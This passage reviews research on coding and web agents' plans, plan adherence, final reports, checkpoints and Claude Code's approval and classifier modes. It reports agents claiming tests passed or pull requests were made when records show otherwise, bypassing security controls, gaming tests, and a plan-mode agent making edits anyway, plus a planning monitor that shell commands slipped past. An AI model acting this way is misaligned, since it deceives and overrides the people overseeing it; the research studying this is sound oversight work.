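The paper's claim that a bad plan does more harm than no plan is less well supported. DeepSeek-R1 had some of the largest losses, often because it kept formatting its tool calls incorrectly until the run ended. This happened on 349 tasks when the researchers removed the reproduction phase, but also on 413 when they added a harmless summary at the end. For this model, the errors seem to have come from changing the prompt at all, rather than from a worse plan.

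Only two of the four models, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, followed the plan significantly more closely on tasks they solved than on tasks they failed. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and to follow the plan more closely on hard ones, which it was more likely to fail anyway. Each model also solved between 11 and 34 tasks without the plan that it had failed with the plan, though much of this was chance. In the cases the researchers inspected, the agent following the plan had written a faulty test for the bug and kept changing its code to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote the correct fix, possibly because it had seen the solution in training.

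Average adherence was 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that is less likely to be in models' training data. The comparison used only 31 tasks, but it suggests that agents may depart from a plan most when the work is difficult, when users have the most reason to want one.

### Plans and reports in real sessions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* examines recorded sessions from SWE-chat rather than benchmark runs. In 2,646 of these sessions, the agent had stated a plan that the researchers could compare with its actions. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of the planned steps.

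The researchers sorted the planned steps and the agent's actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Divergence was the share of the planned sequence that didn't occur in order. If the plan was to read, write and run something, and the agent skipped the writing, divergence would be one-third. The average was 0.36. This measure can miss serious departures, since deleting a file and testing it might both count as running a command. It can also exaggerate departures, because a language model extracted the steps from the agents' prose, and about 19% of the steps in a hand-checked sample weren't stated in the text.

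These were the agents' own plans, including remarks made midway through the work. There is no sign that users had approved most of them, and agents might follow an approved plan more closely. But in the 535 sessions with both a formal task list and plans in ordinary prose, the two overlapped only weakly (0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1). The task list usually came early and described the user's request, while the prose plans came later and described the next few code changes. A user who approves the list may therefore never see the plan that guides the detailed work.

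Departing from the plan didn't predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). This is an imperfect measure of quality, since developers can leave poor code in place, but the result doesn't support the idea that an agent should always keep to its first plan.

Users may not learn about a departure from the agent's final report. The average report referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session has 59 actions and the report makes four claims. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its actions (correlation 0.55).

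Part of that correlation is built into the measure. A report can resemble the plan more closely than it resembles the actions only if the agent departed from the plan, because otherwise anything the report shares with the plan is also in the record of actions. The researchers also classified the plan and the report by their wording but the actions by tool and command, which could make the two texts look more alike than they are. Reports from the sessions with the most divergence did mostly lean towards the plan, which the measure doesn't guarantee, so the drift may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

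In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the commands it had run only searched the text of the test files. In another, it claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but the record showed no such action. The researchers didn't estimate how common such unsupported claims were, because the language model that checked claims agreed poorly with hand coding. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67%, while hand coders accepted 36%.

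Suppose a user approves a plan that ends with "run all tests" and later reads the agent's report that all tests pass. The report matches the plan, so the user has no reason to look further, but the agent may never have run a test. The match is weak evidence that it did, because the same model wrote both the plan and the report. A display that groups actions under the planned steps, as Magentic-UI's does, could also mark any claim of success without a recorded check.

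### Whether the format of the plan matters

How a plan is written can affect how well an executor uses it. In *Plan-and-Patch*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write plans and gave the plans to a separate executor, which had to carry out the steps in order. The tasks were simulated household chores and crafting items in a text game.

One study compared prose plans, which had a heading for each phase and numbered steps, with delimited plans, which put each goal, action, detail and expected result between special labels, as in computer code. The executor completed more tasks with prose plans, by 17.9 to 22.4 percentage points on the chores and 6 to 12 points on the crafting tasks. This is encouraging for editable plans, since people also find numbered prose easier to read. But the difference may not carry over to other models, because the executor was a small general-purpose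 model with no training on these tasks and, as described earlier, success depends on matching the executor to the type of plan.

Labels may have an advantage when a failed plan needs changing, because the framework can replace just the faulty part and keep the surrounding text word for word. On the chores, a type of planner that fills gaps in text repaired 28.4% of failed delimited plans and 21.3% of failed prose plans. On the crafting tasks, the rates were 15.5% and 5.0%. But each format had its own set of failures, and because prose plans failed less often, their failures may have been harder to repair.

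A tool could avoid the choice by showing the user numbered prose while keeping hidden labels around each step. If the agent then revised step 4, the user could see that the other steps were unchanged. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this with users.

### Plans that arrive late, or not at all

A plan can also fail to guide the work because the agent has already started. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately delays planning until a coding agent first asks to edit the project's source code. The system then stops the agent, a second model reads what the agent has found so far and writes a plan, and the agent continues with that plan. In recorded runs, the agent had taken a median of 60% of its actions before the first edit, mostly reading code and running commands.

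The plan raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 16.8 percentage points, depending on the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). The planner, GPT-5.6 Sol, was much stronger than the agent, and this difference seems to have mattered more than the pause. When the researchers resumed 223 failed runs from just before the first edit, the agent solved 9 without a plan, 12 with a plan from its own model and 79 with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol.

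The evidence on timing is weaker. Among 161 failed runs, the agent recovered 56 when the plan came at the system's usual point, 43 when it came after 20% of the original actions and 50 when it came after 90%. None of the differences was statistically significant. The pattern makes sense because an early planner has seen less of the problem and a late one has to undo earlier work. Plan modes that let the agent explore before proposing a plan should get some of the benefit of waiting. But Patel and colleagues gave each run only one plan and didn't update it when later tests revealed something new.

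*Before the First Edit* (Thupakula, 2026) checked whether these plans arrived on time. In the public records, the plan reached 465 of 500 runs in one harness and 486 in another, but only 260 in a third, Pi, which also had the smallest gain. Of the 239 Pi runs in which the system never intervened, 136 still changed existing Python files.

The likely reason is that the system monitored only the editing tool. In 128 of those 136 runs, the agent's call to that tool had returned an error, and in 90 the agent then ran a shell command that appeared to write to the same file. The records don't include copies of the files after each action, so Thupakula could confirm that a shell command had changed the code in only seven runs.

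He then tried different triggers on 39 prepared actions, 24 of which changed source code. A trigger that watched only the editor delivered guidance before three of the 24 changes, and one that also looked for certain shell commands did so before nine. Stopping every tool request caught all 24 but also interrupted the 15 actions that didn't change source code. He deliberately included awkward cases, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary work. In his live tests with small models, the plan came before all 51 observed first changes, but every one used the editor, so the tests didn't cover first changes made outside it.

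A plan mode that blocked only the editor would have the same gap, because the agent could change files through the shell before the user saw a plan.

### Whether agents honour a user's edits

None of these experiments tested plans that users had edited. The closest evidence is the 12-person study of Magentic-UI, in which some participants were disappointed that the agent hadn't incorporated their changes, but the study didn't measure how often this happened.

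An agent could be less likely to follow the user's edits than the rest of a plan, because edits often reflect where the user disagrees with the agent's usual approach. Devstral-small's response to the reordered plan suggests this risk. But an edit is usually specific, recent and made directly by the user, whereas the reordering was one line in a set of general instructions. Newer models may also follow such changes more reliably.

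A test would need to run the same task with and without the edit. Suppose a user changes "sort the hotels by price" to "sort the hotels by distance", and the agent sorts by distance in 90% of runs. If it would have done so in 30% of runs anyway, the edit's effect is:

effect of the edit = 90% − 30% = 60 percentage points

Counting only the 90% would credit the edit for things the agent does out of habit. Researchers could compare edits that change a detail, add a step, delete a step or forbid something, and check whether edits have less effect when the relevant step comes late in a long task. Deletions need particular attention because agents sometimes carry out a deleted step anyway, as the models did with the reproduction step.

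### Which departures need a new approval

Liu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't try to maximise adherence to the plan, because agents can usefully adapt it to the task. The user needs to know whether a departure stays within what they agreed to. An agent that reads one more file than planned is probably still doing what the user wanted, but one that emails a customer because it couldn't find an answer in the files has done something the user never accepted, even if the email solves the problem.

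Magentic-UI returns to the user whenever it writes a new plan. This simple rule treats a minor change, such as a different search term, the same as a serious one, such as a different recipient. It also works only if the agent notices that the plan no longer fits, and an agent that drifts from the plan gradually may never write a new one. Stopping at every action that isn't in the plan would interrupt the user too often. The sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* had a median of six planned steps and 59 actions, so the plans could not have listed most actions individually.

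A more workable rule would depend on what the departure from the plan changes. The following scheme is an inference from these studies, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

| Departure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Another method with the same result and limits | The agent reads an extra file | Continue and record it |
| A planned check that didn't happen | The tests won't run | Continue if the work is reversible, but mark the step as not done |
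| A finding that undermines the goal | The fault is in another company's software | Return with the finding and a revised plan |
| A new consequence | The agent wants to delete data, spend money or contact someone | Ask before acting |
| A conflict with the user's edit | The website the user chose is closed | Ask before substituting another |

Software outside the model can enforce some of these limits. If the approved plan covers one folder and a budget of $50, the software can block changes outside that folder and spending above $50, even if the agent hasn't noticed that it is departing from the plan. The software can't as easily judge whether a finding undermines the goal, but including expected results in the plan would help. In the delimited plans, a step to fetch four blocks of sand includes the game's expected reply, "Got 4 sand". A different reply would be a reason to stop that doesn't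 depend on the agent's own account of its progress.

When the agent does return to the user, it should show which steps have changed, why, and what it has already done. Its diagnosis of the failure needs checking as well as the new steps. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, repairs succeeded less often when the executor had to find the faulty part of the plan from the record of the failed run than when a separate model identified it using a correct plan. The success rate was 12 percentage points lower for one planner and 8.6 points lower for the other.

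Each repaired plan in that experiment also started from the beginning, with the simulated world reset. A user who approves a revised plan halfway through real work can seldom undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has already sent half the emails, the new plan has to specify who received them and whether those people need a correction.

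## Approving a plan compared with supervising the actions

If an agent has to ask before it deletes data or spends money, the user can still step in after approving the plan. The user can also approve every action, check the work at a few chosen points, or wait for the result. These options differ in what the user sees, how much attention they require and which errors go unnoticed.

### One order, four chances to step in

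Suppose someone is cooking for a guest with coeliac disease and asks an agent to order eight pizza ingredients, including a gluten-free base. The agent plans to find each item at an online supermarket, add it to the basket, book a delivery slot and pay. The plan is sound, but the gluten-free base is out of stock and the shop offers a wheat base instead. The agent adds the wheat base to the basket and continues with the order.

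| When the user steps in | What they can see | What it costs | What happens to the order | Errors they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before work | The ingredients and the steps | One short read | They approve a sound plan, since nobody has opened the page yet | Anything that comes up during the work |
| At each action | One request, such as "add pizza base to basket" | Dozens of interruptions | They can refuse the wheat base if they are still reading closely | Forgotten items, which trigger no request, and anything they approve out of habit |
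| At a checkpoint before payment | The whole basket | One pause, and a delay if they are away | They can compare the basket with their list and remove the wheat base | Harm that happens before the checkpoint |
| After the result | The order confirmation | Very little, unless something is wrong | They can spot the wheat base, but have already paid | Errors that leave no trace in the result, such as signing the user up for marketing |

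The user could have prevented the mistake by adding "ask before substituting anything" to the plan. Someone who has had a bad substitution before might think of this, but no plan can cover every page an agent may encounter. For this order, reading the plan and then checking the basket before payment seems sensible. This takes two short interruptions, and the basket shows all eight items together, unlike separate approval requests.

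### How often to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate the best times for such checks. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said they would rather do the work themselves than check every step. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back to the start and read until they found the first bad step. They then explained the correction and waited while the agent redid the rest.

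The researchers turned this pattern into a model that estimates how long the task will take for any choice of next checkpoint:

expected time = time to check + P(no error) × time to finish from the checkpoint + the sum, over all steps since the last check, of P(first error at that step) × (time to find the error, explain it, redo the work and finish from there)

The software works backwards from the final step and picks the checkpoints that give the lowest expected time. There is much less reason to interrupt a more reliable agent. If each step succeeds 87.5% of the time, the chance of completing eight steps without a failure is 0.875⁸, or about 34%. At 99% per step, it is about 92%.

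How much time an extra check saves also depends on where the error is. Suppose the agent takes 20 seconds per step and gets the second of eight steps wrong. With a single check at the end, it has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. With an extra check after step 4, it redoes three, which takes 60 seconds. But if the error is in step 7, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the extra check only shortens the search for the error.

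Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The errors were ones that real agents had made, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item in the shopping task. Everyone did each task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

| Runs compared | Change in completion time with checkpoints |
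|---|---|
| All tasks | -13.5% (from 265 to 229 seconds) |
| Shopping | -17.4% |
| Image editing | -7.5% |
| Cooking game | -15.6% |
| Error early in the task | About -29% |
| Error in the middle | About -2% |
| Error late in the task | +4.5% |

Most participants also preferred checkpoints (39 of 48), while seven preferred a single check at the end. Only a minority felt that checkpoints disrupted their work.

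The time saved is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use. The paired runs behind these figures all seem to have contained an error, although each participant also did one run without one. By the model's estimates, about a third of runs would have no error, and in those the checkpoints only add time. The simulated agent also redid every step after the mistake. In the pizza order, swapping the base wouldn't require adding the tomatoes again, so the shopping result in particular may overstate the time saved. The model also counts time as if the user waits at the screen. If the user goes out for an hour, an agent that stops at its first checkpoint after two minutes will have done almost nothing when they return.

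The model also assumes that people notice every error when they check. In the first study, participants missed an error in five of 40 runs. Later searches would exclude a missed error, because the model treats all work before an accepted checkpoint as correct and starts any later search after that point. Zhou and colleagues report how long people took and what they preferred, but not how many errors they caught, so the study can't show that checkpoints improve oversight.

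The model measures only time, so a minute spent redoing a search counts the same as a minute spent cancelling a wrong payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later versions could include money and risk, and could require a check before high-stakes actions no matter how reliable the agent is. Money and risk alone are enough to justify the check before payment in the pizza order.

They didn't compare checkpoints with plan approval or with approval of every action. Their results indirectly support reviewing a plan, since early errors caused the most rework and a plan is the only thing the user can correct before the agent has done any work. But this applies only to errors in the plan.

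### Taking part in each decision

Checkpoints can also depend on what the agent is about to decide. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees the formula, the cells involved and an explanation, and can ask a question or correct that step alone. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA creates a second version of the work and keeps the first, so the user can compare them.

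The design came from a study in which eight people used an early version to plan orders for a food warehouse. They liked following the work step by step, but found very small steps tedious and large ones hard to check. Five of them hesitated to make changes because they couldn't predict what would happen to the later steps.

The researchers then asked 16 people to do one spreadsheet task with PISTA and a similar one with a stripped-down version, which did all the work and then summarised it. They conclude that meaningful oversight requires "active participation in decisions as they are made", not better ways to review finished work.

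The results don't establish this claim, though it is plausible because a wrong formula is easier to spot when the agent writes it than after 500 cells depend on it. Participants met 53% of the task requirements with PISTA, which let them inspect every step, and 50% without it. Sessions with PISTA revealed an average of 2.12 issues, compared with 1.75 without it. This difference is small, the paper reports no significance test for it, and the counts include issues that the software itself detected. The flight experiment also gives the claim little support, because supervising the agent's actions barely changed the average success rate.

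The comparison also can't rule out that better review afterwards would work as well, because the stripped-down version offered only a summary. A fairer baseline would have shown the same formulas and explanations once the work was finished.

PISTA also involved users before the work began, by showing them an overview of its plan and an editable list of decisions, such as how to handle missing values. Five participants said this feature flagged problems they would otherwise have missed. Some of the benefit that Sabouri and colleagues attribute to taking part during execution may therefore have come from something close to plan review. Testing a version with only the overview and the list would have separated the two effects.

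The study is better evidence that taking part changes how people understand the work. When participants explained what the agent had done, they made an average of 4.38 relevant points after using PISTA and 2.94 after using the other version. PISTA had just shown them explanations of the formulas, so they had more to repeat. Still, a user who can explain a spreadsheet is probably better able to defend or correct it. Twelve of the 16 participants also felt more ownership of the result.

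Participants also trusted PISTA more, although its results were hardly better. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that taking part creates the conditions for calibrated trust, but they didn't measure whether people trusted correct steps and distrusted wrong ones. One participant said that trusting PISTA meant they didn't need to check as thoroughly. If people trust the work more because they took part in it, and not because it is correct, they may stop checking too soon.

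### The case for approving plans instead of actions

Developers who favour plan approval can point to how often users approve single actions when asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless.

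Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, a pattern often called approval fatigue. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They were also working in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own projects.

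Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of the requests for single actions. This fits the argument that people make better decisions when an agent asks them fewer, larger questions. A plan appears before the user has tired of approving requests, and "replace the payment library" is easier to judge than 60 separate commands.

But people may reject a plan without finding an error in it. Anthropic doesn't give the reasons for the rejections, which may include changes of mind and requests for a small revision. A plan also leaves more room for disagreement than a command to list the files in a folder. The figure doesn't show how many flawed plans people approved, or how often they edited a plan before accepting it. A test like the one with the 1,053 testers, but with a dangerous step planted in a plan, would be much more informative.

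Anthropic published these numbers to defend a product change that replaces users' approval of actions with a software classifier rather than with approval of a plan. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team subscriptions have used this automatic mode by default. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking about each action.

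In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of those it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Having testers approve each action therefore added very little protection beyond the automatic check.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their projects could explain some of the gap. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

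Many users have stopped approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new Claude Code users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often during complex tasks. They seem to be replacing routine approval with occasional intervention, which works only if they notice when something is going wrong. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, six of the eight participants said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take over at any time.

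If software handles routine approvals by default, the plan becomes one of the few places where the user can still say what the work is for. The classifier can't fully replace this, because one that looks for destructive actions would probably not flag a wheat pizza base, even if the user needed a gluten-free one.

### Failures a plan could have revealed

How many failures a user can catch by reading a plan depends on which failures are common. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. They found 6,623 failures and sorted them into 23 categories. The table regroups these categories by what a plan could have shown. The regrouping is an inference, and many categories contain cases that belong in another row.

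| What a plan could do | Failures | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Show the fault directly | A plan that is needlessly complicated, leaves out a goal or changes it | 2% |
| Show the fault in some cases, if it is specific enough | Breaking an instruction, wasting resources, doing unrequested work, taking drastic action without asking, misdescribing files or tools, unjustified confidence, exposing data, giving in to a user who is wrong, using helper agents without permission | 48% |
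| Help the user notice afterwards | Departing from the expected procedure, stopping before the work is done | 16% |
| Little or nothing | Running on without progress, reporting work that never happened, bypassing security controls, gaming a test, failing to adapt to new circumstances, asking too often, working outside its role, flattery, overrating its own work, false references | 34% |

By this count, a plan could have revealed at most about half of the reported failures in advance, and the real share is probably much lower. Breaking an instruction, the largest category in the second row, accounts for 13% of all reports. A plan could reveal this if it included a forbidden step, but an agent can also write a plan that follows the instruction and then break the instruction during execution.

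One user in the first row spent a long time reviewing plans because the agent kept proposing unneeded components, such as a new email service when the project already had one. Plan review was working as intended in this case. The paper paraphrases a complaint from the third row as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

The pizza order would probably count as a failure to adapt to new circumstances, which makes up only 0.5% of the reports. That share may be low because unexpected pages are a minor problem, or because users who receive the wrong pizza base report that the agent ignored their instructions.

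These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often each failure happens. Most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or in running their own models, and the language model that sorted them missed about a third of the failures in a check against human labels. Over the 18 months, the share of reports about failures to follow instructions, plans or procedures fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about wasted resources, endless running and stopping early grew. If that continues, users will be able to spot a smaller share of failures by reading the plan, because a plan rarely shows that an agent will get stuck in a loop.

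Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five of the 23 categories. Users tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (correlation of -0.61). They rated bypassing security controls as the most severe, at 4.24 out of 5. An agent usually does this when something blocks it, so a plan written beforehand is unlikely to include it.

When asked how they would respond to a failure, participants most often suggested changing their instructions. Some combined several safeguards. One, for example, no longer lets the agent write code until they have agreed on the scope, limits time and repeated attempts, and requires approval before the agent expands the task. The time limit would stop an endless loop that no one could have predicted from the plan.

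Mittal and colleagues also recommend a dry run, which previews the whole task before the agent does it for real. For the pizza order, an agent could fill the basket without paying. Unlike the plan, this would bring up the out-of-stock page. But it would take nearly as long as the order itself, and many tasks can't be rehearsed without doing harm.

### Whether plan approval gives false assurance

The main argument against plan approval is that it can make people feel safer than they are. Users approve the plan when they know least about what the agent will encounter. Approval then gives them a reason to stop watching, and Mozannar and colleagues list less monitoring as a benefit of a plan. If the agent departs from the plan, its final report may still resemble the plan closely enough to hide this. An employer could also treat the approval as proof that the user authorised whatever happened,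 even if the user had agreed only to "update the customer records".

Software can make a similar mistake about consent. Anthropic found that when the classifier allowed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but treated a general request, such as one to tidy up a code change, as permission for that action. An approved plan contains many such general phrases, so a permission system that relies on the plan could make the same mistake.

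The strength of this argument depends on whether approving a plan makes people less watchful, which nobody seems to have measured. To test this, researchers could show two groups the same plan, ask only one group to approve it, then have the agent depart from the plan partway through and record who notices. If both groups noticed equally often, the problem would be the long unsupervised runs, not the approval.

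Defenders of plan approval can reply that it doesn't have to catch every error if other safeguards limit what the agent can do. No single safeguard would catch all three errors in the pizza order. A user reading the plan could notice the wrong delivery date, a spending limit could stop the agent from buying 80 pizza bases, and a pause before payment would give the user a chance to spot the wheat base.

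This reply is convincing as long as the safeguards miss different things. Action approvals added only six catches to the classifier's 937 because the testers missed nearly everything that the classifier missed. Plan review could add more, because users can judge whether the work serves their purpose, which an automatic check for dangerous actions can't easily do. But no experiment has compared the same limits with and without plan approval. The attacks on Magentic-UI don't show the effect of plan approval either, because that test combined several safeguards.

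The reply also holds only if the limits still apply after the user approves the plan. If approving "clean up the old files" also switches off the check on deletions, one careless click bypasses both the plan review and the deletion check. An approval screen could avoid this by listing the actions that the agent will still ask about, such as paying, deleting files or contacting someone. The list would also make clear that the user has not yet agreed to those actions.

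A scenario based on real reports, described in the survey by Mittal and colleagues, shows why it helps to both approve the plan and supervise the actions. A user put Claude Code into plan mode and expected it only to read the project and propose steps. Instead, it began queuing file edits and commands. The user had also set every action to require approval, and rejected most of the changes before they took effect. A couple took effect anyway, and the user had to undo them by hand.
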